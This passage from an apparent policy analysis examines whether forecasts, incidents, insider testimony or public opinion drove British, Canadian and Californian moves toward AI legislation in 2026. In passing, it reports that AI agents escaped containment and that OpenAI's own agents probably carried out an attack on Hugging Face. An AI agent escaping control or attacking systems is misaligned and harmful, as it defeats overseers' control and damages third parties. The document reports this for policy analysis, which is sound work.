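This answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of his evidence. UA.News reports that he told the same hearing that waiting until the G20 summit of November 2027 to respond would be too late. The business committee had insisted 12 days earlier that the search for an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. A government can negotiate and draft at the same time, and a published draft might help its negotiators by showing other countries what Britain was prepared to require of its own developers.

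Burnham responded differently to the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions than to the warning about future AI. After the attack, he ordered an urgent investigation, a review of every department's defences and an amendment committing the government to consider whether the cyber bill should cover its own services. Each measure had a subject, someone responsible for it and something to deliver. The AI warning led to a Cabinet committee and a diplomatic programme whose main result is due a year later.

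The steps he said would follow were similar, and neither was a bill on advanced AI. According to UA.News, the King was to host a session on AI principles at the palace on Friday 4 December. Downing Street promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December.

### What seems to have changed minds

Forecasts alone have had an uneven effect. In 2016 and 2018, forecasts that strong AI was remote gave committees a reason not to ask for a law. In 2023, when prominent researchers started to talk about extinction, ministers set up an institute and held a summit. The debates of early 2026 included many predictions, some with timelines as short as five years, but ministers went no further. It seems that forecasts can lead a government to monitor a danger, which costs little and provokes little opposition, without leading it to impose duties on companies it hopes will invest.

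Test results have mattered less in Britain than one might expect, given that it has the best-funded public testers. Ministers mostly cited AISI's work as proof that the voluntary system was working. The institute did get the Prime Minister's attention with a letter, but that letter was based largely on what developers had told it about their own research. A private warning to the Prime Minister may contain much the same information as a rising curve in a technical report, but only the warning requires a particular person to respond.

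There is stronger evidence that the incidents prompted the business committee's proposals. The committee named them in its summary, and some of the proposals fit them closely. In 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned about testers' access to models before release. *Guardrails for growth* also covers containment and internal use, where the July failures occurred.

Most of the other gaps were older. Parliament had heard about liability since 2023 at the latest, and about thresholds and access since 2024. In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern, in which proposals circulate among specialists for years until an event opens a "policy window" and somebody pushes one through. On this account, both forecasts and incidents contribute to lawmaking, since worried specialists write the proposals and incidents lead legislators to consider them.

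Insiders' testimony may have mattered as much. The business committee began the announcement of its inquiry by mentioning new whistleblower evidence, the resignations of safety experts and warnings from security chiefs. Insiders make a forecast harder to dismiss because they have seen the unreleased models and have often given up money to speak, but they can still be wrong about the date. Burnham credited a different kind of insider when he told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and praised Kanishka Narayan for raising everyone's understanding of the subject since.

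Public attention is the hardest influence to separate from the rest, because incidents and insiders both work partly by attracting it. The United States may soon offer a test. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and promised a long list of investigations. But the poll combined AI with data centres, and a voter who is angry about a data centre raising her electricity bill has not asked for a law on superintelligence. Some incoming committee chairs were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

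### Canada and California

Canada's ethics committee heard starker forecasts than most British committees, including Krueger's estimate of about five years, and heard them before the summer's incidents. Forecasts can therefore lead to hearings without an incident. Neither forecasts nor incidents prompted Canada's one attempt at a broad AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The government introduced it in June 2022, before ChatGPT and without any notable accident. The bill died in January 2025 for a reason unrelated to AI, when the Prime Minister suspended Parliament.

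California's legislature is the best example of one acting on forecasts rather than waiting for an incident. It passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, both aimed mainly at disasters that nobody has seen. SB 53 concerns risks that a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The governor signed it nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

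Part of the explanation is constitutional. A Californian senator who believes a forecast can start with a bill and needs the governor's approval only at the end, whereas a select committee has to persuade ministers first. It also matters that the governor vetoed the stricter bill and signed the milder one, which is consistent with the British record, where forecasts have led to modest measures but not strict ones.

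### What the order of events can't show

The argument above depends on the order of events, which is weak evidence of cause in the autumn of 2026. Between the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 16 July and the hearing on 13 October, no three weeks passed without another alarming announcement from a developer, an investigator or an insider, so a committee that had picked its date at random would still have seemed to be responding to one.

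In the same weeks, Burnham became Prime Minister and his government merged the department responsible for AI with the business department, which widened the business committee's remit. The committee might have taken up AI safety that autumn even if no agent had escaped, because AISI had become its responsibility. Narayan was promoted to attend Cabinet on 20 July, after the attack. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack only that same day, so the finding is very unlikely to have caused the promotion.

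The Liaison Committee session has a similar difficulty. AISI dated its letter 29 November, and Burnham announced the Cabinet committee the next day. Governments rarely design a Cabinet committee overnight, so he had probably already decided on it and may have used the letter only to explain the decision.

Politicians do not always cite the evidence that convinced them. A committee worried about superintelligence might write about recent incidents because ministers find them harder to dismiss. Inquiries that members considered and rejected leave no report, so the record exaggerates how often an event leads to action. Incidents can also mislead, just as forecasts can. According to Associated Press, Burnham inferred from the speed and nature of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that it had used AI, while the authorities had not yet determined who was behind it. The reviews will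 go ahead even if the investigation finds that AI played only a small part.

The business committee may provide better evidence in 2027. It has said it will keep its inquiry open and return to questions the government hasn't answered. If it keeps pressing for a bill through six months without an incident, the incidents of 2026 probably prompted its push but weren't the whole cause. The case that legislatures wait for incidents will look much stronger if the committee's members move on to other subjects until the next attack.
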